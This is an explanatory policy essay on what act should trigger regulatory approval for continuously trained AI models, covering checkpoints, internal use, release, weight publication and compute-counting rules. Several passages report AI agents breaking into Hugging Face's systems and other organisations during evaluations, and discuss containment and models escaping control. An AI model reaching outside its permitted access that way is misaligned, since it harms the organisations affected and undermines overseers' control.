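# What should need approval when AI models are developed continuously

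## Approval of AI models and why it needs a defined event

An approval law forbids a company from doing something until a public authority has agreed to it. Most countries regulate medicines this way. A firm may test a drug under supervision, but it may not sell the drug until a regulator has reviewed the evidence and approved it. A similar law for artificial intelligence would require a developer to get permission before it trained, used or released a powerful model. The act that needs permission is the authorizable event. With a drug, the event is easy to identify because the pill on sale is chemically the same as the one tested in the trials.

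When an AI model is developed continuously, a regulator has no fixed event to which it can attach approval. Suppose a developer starts training a model in January, and its software saves a copy every few hours. By March, one of those copies writes better code than any model the company sells, and the engineers begin using it for their own work while training continues. In May, the company trains a copy further on conversation and coding, then releases it. In July, it replaces the released model with a version that has had six more weeks of training, but keeps the old name. In September, without changing the model, it connects it to a web browser, a memory and a program that lets it run code, and the model starts completing tasks it previously left unfinished. If a statute required approval for "a new model", the company and its regulator could each defend a different date as the day the new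 model appeared.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese described the difficulty early, in *Regulating Machine Learning* (2023): what people call "an" algorithm is often a family of algorithms working together, and its makers keep replacing the members with better ones. Coglianese's example was ChatGPT, which is still a good one.

### How developers make a model

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns an input into an output. Before training, the weights are random and the model produces gibberish.

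Pretraining comes first. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the program compares the prediction with the real continuation and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on real numbers. The American frontier laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 29 days to reach it.

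During training, the software saves checkpoints, partly so that a hardware failure doesn't force the developer to start over. Each checkpoint is a complete model that the developer can test, copy or deploy. The last checkpoint differs from the one before it by a few hours of training, and the developer chooses when to stop.

After pretraining, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers so that it responds to requests instead of just continuing text. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of models' recent skill in mathematics and programming comes from this stage. The developer may already be using the model within the company by this point, which is called internal deployment. Release means either selling access over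 the internet while keeping the weights on the developer's own computers, or publishing the weights for anyone to download. Updates then continue for as long as the product is offered.

Capability can grow by several routes once a first version exists, and they leave very different traces.

| Route | What someone does | Do weights change? | New training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training | The developer resumes large-scale training of its own model | Yes | Large |
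| Fine-tuning | The developer or an outsider trains a finished model on narrower data | Yes | Usually small |
| Distillation | Someone trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one | Yes, in the model that learns | Often far less than the stronger model took |
| Merging | Someone combines the weights of several models arithmetically | Yes | Little or none |
| Expansion | The developer adds new weights to a trained model and trains it further | Yes | Varies |
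| Scaffolding | Someone adds tools, memory or control loops around the model | No | None |
| More run-time computing | The operator lets the model work longer, or runs many copies at once | No | None |

Scaffolding is now an ordinary part of the product. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* describes platforms, often called "harnesses", that connect a model to a computer so that it can operate the computer's functions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the single model a "decidedly suboptimal" target for frontier regulation because powerful systems combine several models with other software and hardware. A rule that covers only the weights would miss the September change in the example above.

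### Approval and the duties that resemble it

People in policy debates use "licensing" and "oversight" loosely, but the arrangements these words cover differ in ways that matter here. An approval requirement makes an act unlawful until an authority agrees to it, and the authority may refuse because it thinks the model is too dangerous. Notification only requires the developer to tell the authority something before carrying on. Registration puts a company or a model on an official list. A duty to publish a report gives outsiders information but gives nobody a veto. A power to block lets an official order a stop, but no one needs permission in advance.

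The FRONTIER Act contains all of these except approval. Its registration clause resembles a licence in that no large frontier developer could build, deploy or run a frontier model unless it had a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department and had paid a fee. ("Large" means, over the preceding three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development.) The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. It contains nothing about any model, and the clause gives the official who receives it no ground to reject it because a model looks unsafe.

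The bill's other duties are similar. A developer would have to publish a report on a new or substantially modified model, but could do so as late as the moment of deployment. It would have 72 hours to notify the government of a critical safety incident, such as a theft of weights or a loss of control. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private assessor, who would report to the government at least every six months.

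Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors. The Secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, based on a preliminary determination, but it would lapse after 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

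That last provision is the real difference between blocking and approval. When nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous, the developer can go ahead under a blocking power but has to wait under an approval rule.

Approval needs a more exactly defined event than a blocking power or a reporting requirement does. An official with the power to block models can act on any model that causes alarm, at any stage, without having defined the moment beforehand. A developer unsure whether it has to publish a report can publish one anyway, which takes some staff time. But a developer unsure whether it needs approval must either halt work for weeks over what may be a routine update or continue and perhaps break the law.

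### What a trigger must specify

A trigger is the rule that decides when a duty begins. A usable trigger for approval must specify the object, the act, the measure and the person responsible, as in this hypothetical rule: "A developer must obtain approval before its staff first use, for any purpose except testing, a checkpoint trained with more than 10^26 FLOP." If any of these parts were missing, people could disagree about when the rule applies or who must comply.

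Approval could apply to one set of weights, the system around them, or the service customers see. These don't match one to one, since the same weights can run in a dozen products and a single product can switch between several models in a day.

A legislature can require approval for starting a training run, passing some point within it, using the model internally, or releasing it. Even "deploy" needs a careful definition. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer deploys a model when it lets an outsider use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company that let only its own employees use a model would therefore not have deployed it, so any provision of the bill meant to cover internal use has to mention it separately.

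The measure determines which cases count. It might be training compute, a capability threshold (a level of ability shown by tests), or a delta (the measured difference between a changed model and an earlier baseline version). American legislators have mostly chosen training compute, and they include the compute used for later modifications in the total.

The original developer is the obvious choice for the person responsible until somebody else changes the model. A downstream modifier, who alters a model that another organisation developed, may have no record of the original training. The original developer may never learn of the alteration, especially if it has published the weights.

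### Where the law stands in December 2026

Neither the European Union nor any American state makes developers wait for permission before they train or release a general-purpose model. China comes closer.

The EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model above a compute threshold to notify the European Commission within two weeks and to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. The Commission can order a model off the market, but it does not approve models before release. General-purpose AI has its own chapter because it fits badly into the rest of the Act. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the rest of the Act treats AI as a product and relies on the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets the requirements.

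California adopted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The statutory text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires safety frameworks, published reports and incident reports. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

New York enacted the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to match California's SB 53 closely. The act requires developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a frontier model (Future of Privacy Forum, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*). Both states reserve the heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026).

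Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which has the same pattern of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. John Bailey, who compares the three state laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), thinks compulsory transparency is the right place to start because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's model as one where companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. They also expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before allowing its deployment, which is a step towards approval.

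The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would displace much of this state legislation. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists no later action.

California may go further on its own. On 18 November 2026 the Governor's office announced an expert panel's recommendations, which are not yet law, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) lists among them independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment, and state powers to cap how far AI systems design their own successors and to order an emergency shutdown. Compulsory testing at every stage would amount to approval only if someone had to approve the model before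 the next stage began, and the published outline leaves that point open.

#### China's filing and registration of services

Chinese regulators apply their rules to the service. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including providers abroad. They exclude companies and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Han Kun Law Offices (2023) warned its clients soon after the rules appeared that the line between public and non-public services is unclear. A trial version with enough test users may already count as public, and so may a tool that a business buys and then offers to its own customers.

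A service needs a full filing if it has what the rules describe as public-opinion attributes or a capacity for social mobilisation. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau, sets out the steps. The company collects a form from the provincial cyberspace office and assesses its own model. It then submits a safety assessment report along with its user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. It also provides test accounts, some with its additional content controls switched on and some without. Provincial officials read the documents and test the model. If they are satisfied, they send the file to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which reviews it again and either grants a filing number or makes the company start over. Because officials can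 test a model and withhold the number, the filing is in effect an approval system, and the event that requires approval is the public launch.

A service built on an already filed model usually needs only registration, provided it calls that model directly, through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) or in some other way. The company does not submit a safety assessment report, and its "launch number" comes from a different series. The Guangzhou bureau describes the same review path for filing and registration, up to the national regulator, but according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, local offices alone handle registration. By its count, China had 796 filed services and 481 registered applications or functions on 28 February 2026, so a large share already use the lighter route.

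The lighter route applies only to companies that *call* the filed model. If a company instead downloads open weights and trains them further, nothing in the registration rule clearly excuses it from a full filing. Providers must also file changes to a service that already has its number, but the Guangzhou guide gives no threshold for how large a change must be to count. So the January-to-September puzzle also arises in China, but for updates rather than the first launch.

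### Four tests of a good trigger

A proposed event can be judged by whether the developer can predict it, whether it occurs before the danger, whether the developer can avoid it by rearranging the work, and whether it excludes harmless changes.

Developers need to be able to foresee the event that triggers approval, because an application takes time. In February 2026, Beijing officials announced as an achievement that they had cut the average filing to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). A developer that learns of the triggering event only afterwards can't apply in time. Compute works well as a trigger because a company books its chips long before a large training run begins, but a dangerous-capability test works badly when the score is a surprise.

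Approval cannot prevent a harm that occurs before the event that triggers it, however clearly that event is defined. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Requiring approval for public release would not have stopped the break-in unless the model running the agents had already been released. The same problem applies to theft, because a thief can take the weights of a model that its owner never meant to sell.

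Developers can avoid approval mostly through bookkeeping, such as keeping an old name if the rule defines a new model by its name, or splitting a training run in two if the rule looks at single runs. The FRONTIER Act addresses one such move by counting a company's revenue and spending together with those of its affiliates. A model can also fall outside a rule without any attempt at evasion. Critics of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, objected that its fixed compute threshold would miss smaller models that reached worrying abilities through more efficient training, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) review of the state bills that followed it.

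The same critics complained that the line would fail to exempt harmless development far from the frontier. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) similarly criticizes overly broad definitions of "frontier model". The burden would not fall only on industry, because developers change their models constantly and many of the changes fix faults. A rule that held every update for two months would also delay security repairs.

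The tests conflict, and no event easily passes all of them. Requiring approval for each checkpoint would give the developer plenty of warning, come early and leave little room for evasion. But checkpoints are saved automatically several times a day, and an official would have to sign off on each one.

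## Which act to approve: training, internal use or release

Nobody could approve every checkpoint, so a legislature that wants to require approval has to choose a few specific acts that need it. The six serious candidates are starting a training run, passing a set point within the run, first using the model inside the company, using it for AI research, offering it to customers through an interface, and publishing its weights.

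The choice is hard because evidence about a model grows along with its opportunities to cause harm. Before training, there is no model that could hurt anyone, but also none for an authority to test. At release, testers can examine the finished model, but the company may already have used it internally for months.

### The early case for licensing

Many of the arguments date from July 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They worried that a model could acquire dangerous abilities without its developer expecting or noticing them, that it would be hard to make safeguards on a released model reliable, and that a model could spread quickly once somebody copied or stole it. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, with a regulator able to enforce them. They would have reserved licensing, the strictest option they considered,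 for the riskiest activities, and they thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023.

They also noted that a licence could cover deployment or development. A deployment licence would work much like drug approval. But they doubted that it would be enough by itself, since thieves can take a model before release, and companies try models on staff and small groups of testers well before the public sees them. Some owners might never sell a model and instead sell what they invent with it. A development licence could cover these cases by requiring good security and a risk assessment before a new training run.

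The point about internal use was mostly hypothetical in 2023, but it is now central to the argument, and OpenAI's rules reflect the change. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the more severe "Critical" level, the company must have safeguards in place during development, even if it has no plan to deploy the model.

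OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI runs these reviews itself. An internal advisory group can check the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. A public authority could require its own approval at the same points.

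The table compares the six acts. Its last column assumes that the act went ahead and turned out to be a mistake.

| Act | What an authority could examine beforehand | Harm already possible | What the developer could still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Plans, security, earlier models | None from this model | Nearly everything: it can stop the run and delete the weights |
| Passing a set point in training | An unfinished checkpoint | Theft, or damage by the model during training and tests | Most things, short of theft or outside damage |
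| First internal use | A nearly finished model and its test results | The same | Staff access, but not leaked data |
| Use in AI research | The same model, plus its planned tasks | Any harm from other internal use | Little, once later models build on its work |
| Release through an interface | The finished model, its safeguards and a record of internal use | Any harm from internal use | Customer access, but not what customers did with it |
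| Release of weights | The finished model, and how easily outsiders can remove its safeguards | Misuse through the interface, if there is one | Almost nothing |

### Starting a training run

An authority that approves training has to decide before there is a model to test. It can study the plan for the training run, inspect the developer's security and look at tests of earlier models. Developers can forecast fairly well how much next-word prediction will improve with extra computing, but no one can tell from that forecast whether the model will be able to break into a company's network.

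The main objection to approval before training is that the authority would have to judge abilities that don't exist yet. If it were strict, it would forbid many harmless runs, and if it were lenient, its approval would mean very little. Defenders can reply that the authority would instead judge the conditions of training, such as whether the weights are protected from theft, whether a half-trained model can reach the internet, and who can stop the run at any hour. A developer can answer these questions before training starts.

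That answer works, but it makes the approval an assessment of the developer's networks and staff. Someone still has to examine the model later.

Delaying training looks expensive. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, or about $200 million over six weeks, though a company would find other work for most of the chips. Falling behind competitors may matter more. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The company mainly wanted time to secure the weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely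 more than a few months apart.

Everyone else may gain much less time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, but thought this slightly too low. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which models how fast AI might progress. In its model, research continues while the pretraining run waits.

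These figures are compatible, because Amodei was talking about a company's position in the race and Lifland about when dangerous models arrive. Together they suggest that a mandatory wait before training is a poor way to gain time. A wait makes more sense if the developer has something to fix during it, as Anthropic apparently did.

### Passing a set point within training

A law could let developers begin training without approval but require it before the run passes, say, 10^26 FLOP, or before reinforcement learning starts. The authority would then have a partly trained model to test, although later training may bring out abilities that the test missed.

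The start of reinforcement learning is an attractive point to require approval because the model then begins to act, and may run code and use tools thousands of times as it practises. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a complete argument from evidence about the risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI. Still, a safety case would give an authority a specific document to approve.

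OpenAI's reasons for strict controls during research also support a gate here. As 日本時事新聞 reports, researchers handle models that have not finished their safety training, and they sometimes use them on a larger scale than customers do. OpenAI gives the example of setting 10,000 agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in the mathematics of fluid flow. Training also involves enormous numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

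Stopping a training run partway is technically easy, because the developer can keep the latest checkpoint and resume from it, losing time but little of the work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models that the company intended to deploy. At that time, its largest planned run was still on hold while researchers studied smaller ones. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. It can now cut off the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order.

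Smaller training runs can partly address the problem of unknown capabilities. An authority could refuse to consider a very large run until the developer had used the same methods to train a smaller model and tested it. The results might not carry over to the larger model, but they would be better evidence than a plan.

However, OpenAI chose how long its pauses lasted and knew what it wanted to do during them. A statutory review might take two months and find nothing. Developers could also game a rule that requires approval "before reinforcement learning starts" by alternating between ordinary text prediction and reinforcement learning, which would make the phrase meaningless after the first week. A review point set at a fixed number of FLOP is harder to game, but nothing about the model necessarily changes when training reaches that number.

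### First internal use

Internal use is hard to define because it overlaps with testing. An engineer who asks a half-trained checkpoint to repair some code is both testing it and using it. OpenAI's stages suggest a better definition, in which researchers train and test a model in an isolated environment, and internal deployment begins when staff use it outside that environment for real work.

According to 日本時事新聞, a model at this stage gains access to the internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this step as a major change in risk. Before taking it, the company tests whether the model evades safety restrictions and whether staff can monitor it easily. Some tests replay records of past work from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how the new model behaves in realistic situations. The company also installs the same filters against cyberattacks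 and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

Inspectors could check compliance with a law that required approval before internal use, because someone has to change the model's permissions and the change leaves a record. The authority would also have a nearly finished model to examine. Delay would mostly affect the company's own staff, while customers kept the model they already had. But OpenAI watches how a model behaves in employees' daily work and uses what it learns when deciding on release, so a long wait would postpone some of the best safety evidence.

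If the approval was a mistake, the company could withdraw the model within hours, but it could not recover confidential data that the model had sent elsewhere. It would also have to search its own software for any code the model had written.

A rule that requires approval for internal use "except testing", which is the natural way to write it, would have missed the break-in at Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model, and it broke in during a cybersecurity evaluation. A release rule would also have missed the break-in, because OpenAI did not plan to release the model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations during evaluations.

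An authority needs test results to decide whether to approve a model, so it can't require approval before testing. The sensible arrangement is to allow tests without approval, but only under containment rules that apply from the start of training, and to require approval before the model leaves containment. Of the general options, this one seems to best balance what the authority can know with what it can still prevent. It depends heavily on inspection, though, because outsiders can't see when a company starts using its own model.

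### Use in AI research

A developer that uses a model to build the next one may shorten the time available for testing both. An undetected flaw could also pass from the older model to the new one, for example through training data that the older model wrote or selected. Deleting the older model would not remove its contributions from the new one.

It is hard to decide where to draw the line. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes a wide spectrum. At one end are jobs that companies have given to models for years, such as writing code to filter data or making calculations on chips more efficient. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to do that.

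Most work at an AI company is neither clearly AI research nor clearly separate from it. A model that can edit OpenAI's source code is probably already helping with AI research, even if nobody has labelled the task that way. A separate approval for research use would therefore tend to become an approval for internal use, unless the law listed specific tasks the model may not do. Amodei prefers a waiting period before a much stronger model can help improve later ones. This avoids some of the difficulty, but it limits the pace of development and does not require an authority to judge the model.

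### Release through an interface

Approval traditionally comes at release, when the authority would know most. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI runs more safety tests before release, including automated attacks on its most advanced models, and publishes the results in a document called a system card. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers and reviews alerts its monitors raised during internal use. An authority could ask for all of this.

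Requiring approval before release is well suited to preventing misuse by outsiders, because some harms can't happen without a release. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can't get it from a model that only employees can reach. Release also multiplies the number of users and settings, and gives access to people who deliberately try to make the model do harm. The serious defect of approval at this point is that it comes after internal use has begun and does little about theft, which can happen earlier, or about a model that escapes its developer's control during training.

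A developer can also reverse this kind of release, because the weights stay on its own computers. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that access to two Anthropic models stopped on 12 June 2026 because of American export controls and resumed on 1 July, a day after the restrictions ended. Stopping access could prevent new use, but it could not undo what customers had already done with the models.

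That weakens the case for prior approval. A power to block releases could achieve much of the same protection without delaying harmless ones, provided that officials noticed the problem in time. Delay is also most visible at release, because customers are waiting for better products and the developer earns nothing from a model it has already paid to train.

A release rule must also let outside testers use a model before it is approved. The FRONTIER Act does this by not counting access mainly for development or evaluation as deployment, but the exclusion does not limit how many people may have such access. A developer could offer a "research preview" to thousands of companies, collect their comments and claim that evaluation was the main purpose. A court might well disagree, but only after the preview had taken place.

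### Release of weights

Publishing weights is different because the developer can't take them back. Anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep it, pass it on or train it further, which can remove the safeguards. The authority would therefore have to consider both the original model and what a moderately skilled outsider could turn it into.

The bill treats releasing a model's weights as a separate step. It lists such a release as an example of a "substantial modification" if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A developer that already sells access to a model may therefore have to publish a second report when it releases the weights. But it can publish the report at the same moment as the weights, which is too late for anyone to act on the report before the release.

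Blocking a model after its weights have been released also comes too late. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover fine-tuned and merged versions of the model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It apparently would not bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights and was working alone.

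For these reasons, publishing weights is the clearest case for requiring approval in advance. The finished model can be tested, and a mistaken release can't be undone. Delay does relatively little harm if people can already use the model through an interface, although researchers and businesses that need their own copy would still have to wait. Approval can't prevent theft, because thieves obtain the weights without any lawful act for an authority to approve.

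### What laws and bills choose

The European Union requires early notice but not approval. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to fall under its strictest duties once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. Developers often know before training ends, as stated in the Act's preamble. The developer may argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and may continue training while the Commission considers the argument.

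American bills focus more on deployment. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company can become a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a large enough model, but the public report on that model is due only before or at deployment. If security requires a confidential deployment, the developer may postpone publication and send the report to the Commerce Department instead.

For internal use, the bill relies on periodic reporting. A large developer would have to explain in its published safety framework how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model internally. Every three months, or on another schedule the department accepts, it would also send a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. A developer could start using a new model internally the day after sending a summary, and the model could write a good deal of its successor's code before the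 next summary was due almost three months later.

A draft Senate bill also centres on release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the bill in September. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

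Anthropic circulated another draft in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes a narrow blocking power. It would apply only to a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to issue a blocking order. The News International reports that no other agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

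Safety advocates complained that Anthropic's draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both use the same casualty and damage figures, which appear in the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, but they differ importantly in who has to act first. Under the House bill, the Secretary of Commerce's order takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and courts generally cannot lift a provisional order before the Secretary makes it final. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could presumably keep using the model until the judge ruled. Stanciuc also reports criticism that the draft sets no licensing standards for the outside evaluators who would check the models.

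Both texts require an imminent risk, which in practice delays the decision. Although both mention development, an official would struggle to show that a training run in its first week was about to kill 50 people. Under an approval requirement, the authority can withhold approval without proving that a disaster is close.

Amodei's November outline would apply earlier in development. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has long supported risk assessments for models on commercial release. The new proposal, which Lifland quotes, would also require one whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. Under a defined administrative process, the government could block training, internal deployment or commercial release if the risk to the public was "unacceptable". That standard is looser than imminence, and the proposal covers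 more acts. But the company would write the assessment itself, and the passage doesn't require it to wait for an official answer before going ahead. The proposal also depends on knowing when a frontier model is "new".

Lifland supports the blocking power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. An approval system would face this problem more often than a blocking power, since officials would have to judge every application rather than only the cases that alarmed them.

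States might want to try approval first, but the House bill would probably stop them. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in several areas. One of these areas is rules meant to reduce catastrophic risk by requiring developers to obtain certification or "other approval" as a condition of developing, training or releasing a model. If Congress passed the bill as written, California would find it hard to turn its expert panel's call for testing at every stage into an approval rule.

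## Counting compute across pretraining, checkpoints and continued training

Whichever act needs approval, a law must also specify which models it covers, so that developers don't need approval to train a spam filter. The EU and the American states do this mainly by training compute. This is straightforward when a model comes from a single training run, but when a developer keeps training the same weights, someone has to decide which runs count toward the total.

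### Why lawmakers chose training compute

The choice rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink at a fairly regular rate as developers use more compute for training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses a version in which the error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Doubling the compute then cuts the error by about 10%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 29%. The curve doesn't show when a particular skill will appear, but models with lower errors have generally been better at most tasks, including dangerous ones.

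Because developers can plan their compute in advance, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask them to estimate the total before they start the large pretraining run. An estimate above the threshold starts the two-week notification period. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep monitoring actual and expected compute for as long as the model is in development or use.

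Compute also has the advantage of combining the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number, whereas size alone would mislead. Among the Commission's examples, a language model with 1 billion parameters took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, nearly nine times as much as another with 3.8 billion.

For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the standard estimate is:

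C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute in FLOP is C ≈ 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

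Many large models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), an earlier draft of the guidelines, counted only the active parameters. The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An inspector who doubted one estimate could check it against the other, because the two rely on different records.

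### Adding up a line of versions

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model gives it some reinforcement learning and releases it. The developer then goes back to the pretrained checkpoint, trains it on another 15 trillion tokens, and adds a longer round of reinforcement learning for a second release.

| Step | Starting weights | Compute for this step (FLOP) | Cumulative compute of the result (FLOP) |
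|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Random | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning, first release | Pretrained checkpoint | 1.0 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^25 |
| Continued training | Pretrained checkpoint | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 |
| Reinforcement learning, second release | Checkpoint after continued training | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.28 × 10^26 |

No single run reaches 10^26 FLOP. If the law counted each run separately, the developer would never need approval, even though the second release used 28% more compute than the threshold. Under a cumulative rule, the model crosses the threshold during continued training, after about 11.7 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

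A model's compute total includes only the training that led to its weights. The first round of reinforcement learning doesn't count towards the second release, because the developer built that release from a checkpoint saved before that round. Adding up all the compute the company used would give 1.38 × 10^26 FLOP, which isn't the total for any of its models.

Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate the gap with two hypothetical models. A developer owns Model A, which is below the compute threshold, and wants a more capable model. It could train Model B from scratch, cross the threshold and accept the legal duties. Or it could train Model A further on general-purpose data. This second run would stay below the threshold, but the two runs together would exceed it. If only the latest run counts, the developer avoids the duties, though the improved Model A may be about as capable as Model B. Pistillo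 and Villalobos call this second route fine-tuning, but a run that large on general-purpose data is continued training. A developer might well choose this route because it had already paid for Model A, without considering the law at all.

A cumulative rule also needs to define what counts as training. The European Commission's general principle is that developers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a model writes 100 practice answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer that builds on existing weights must include the compute that went into them. It may leave out the compute for safety tests, failed experiments and training separate models that score answers. It may also leave out the compute used to train a stronger model that it distils, and that amount can be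 very large.

Generating the discarded answers can take more compute than the training itself. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. A developer that keeps one answer in ten therefore uses about 26 operations per parameter for each token it trains on, 20 for generation and six for training, but would report only six if it left out the generation. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating attempts, so two honest companies could report very different totals for the same work. The FRONTIER Act would count "computing for" reinforcement learning, but its definition doesn't specify whether that includes generating the attempts.

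Even with agreed rules, the total is approximate. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.1 × 10^25 and crossed the European threshold. Under an approval rule, whether a training run was legal could depend on an error of that size, and a careful company would apply well before it reached the threshold.

### How the legal definitions differ

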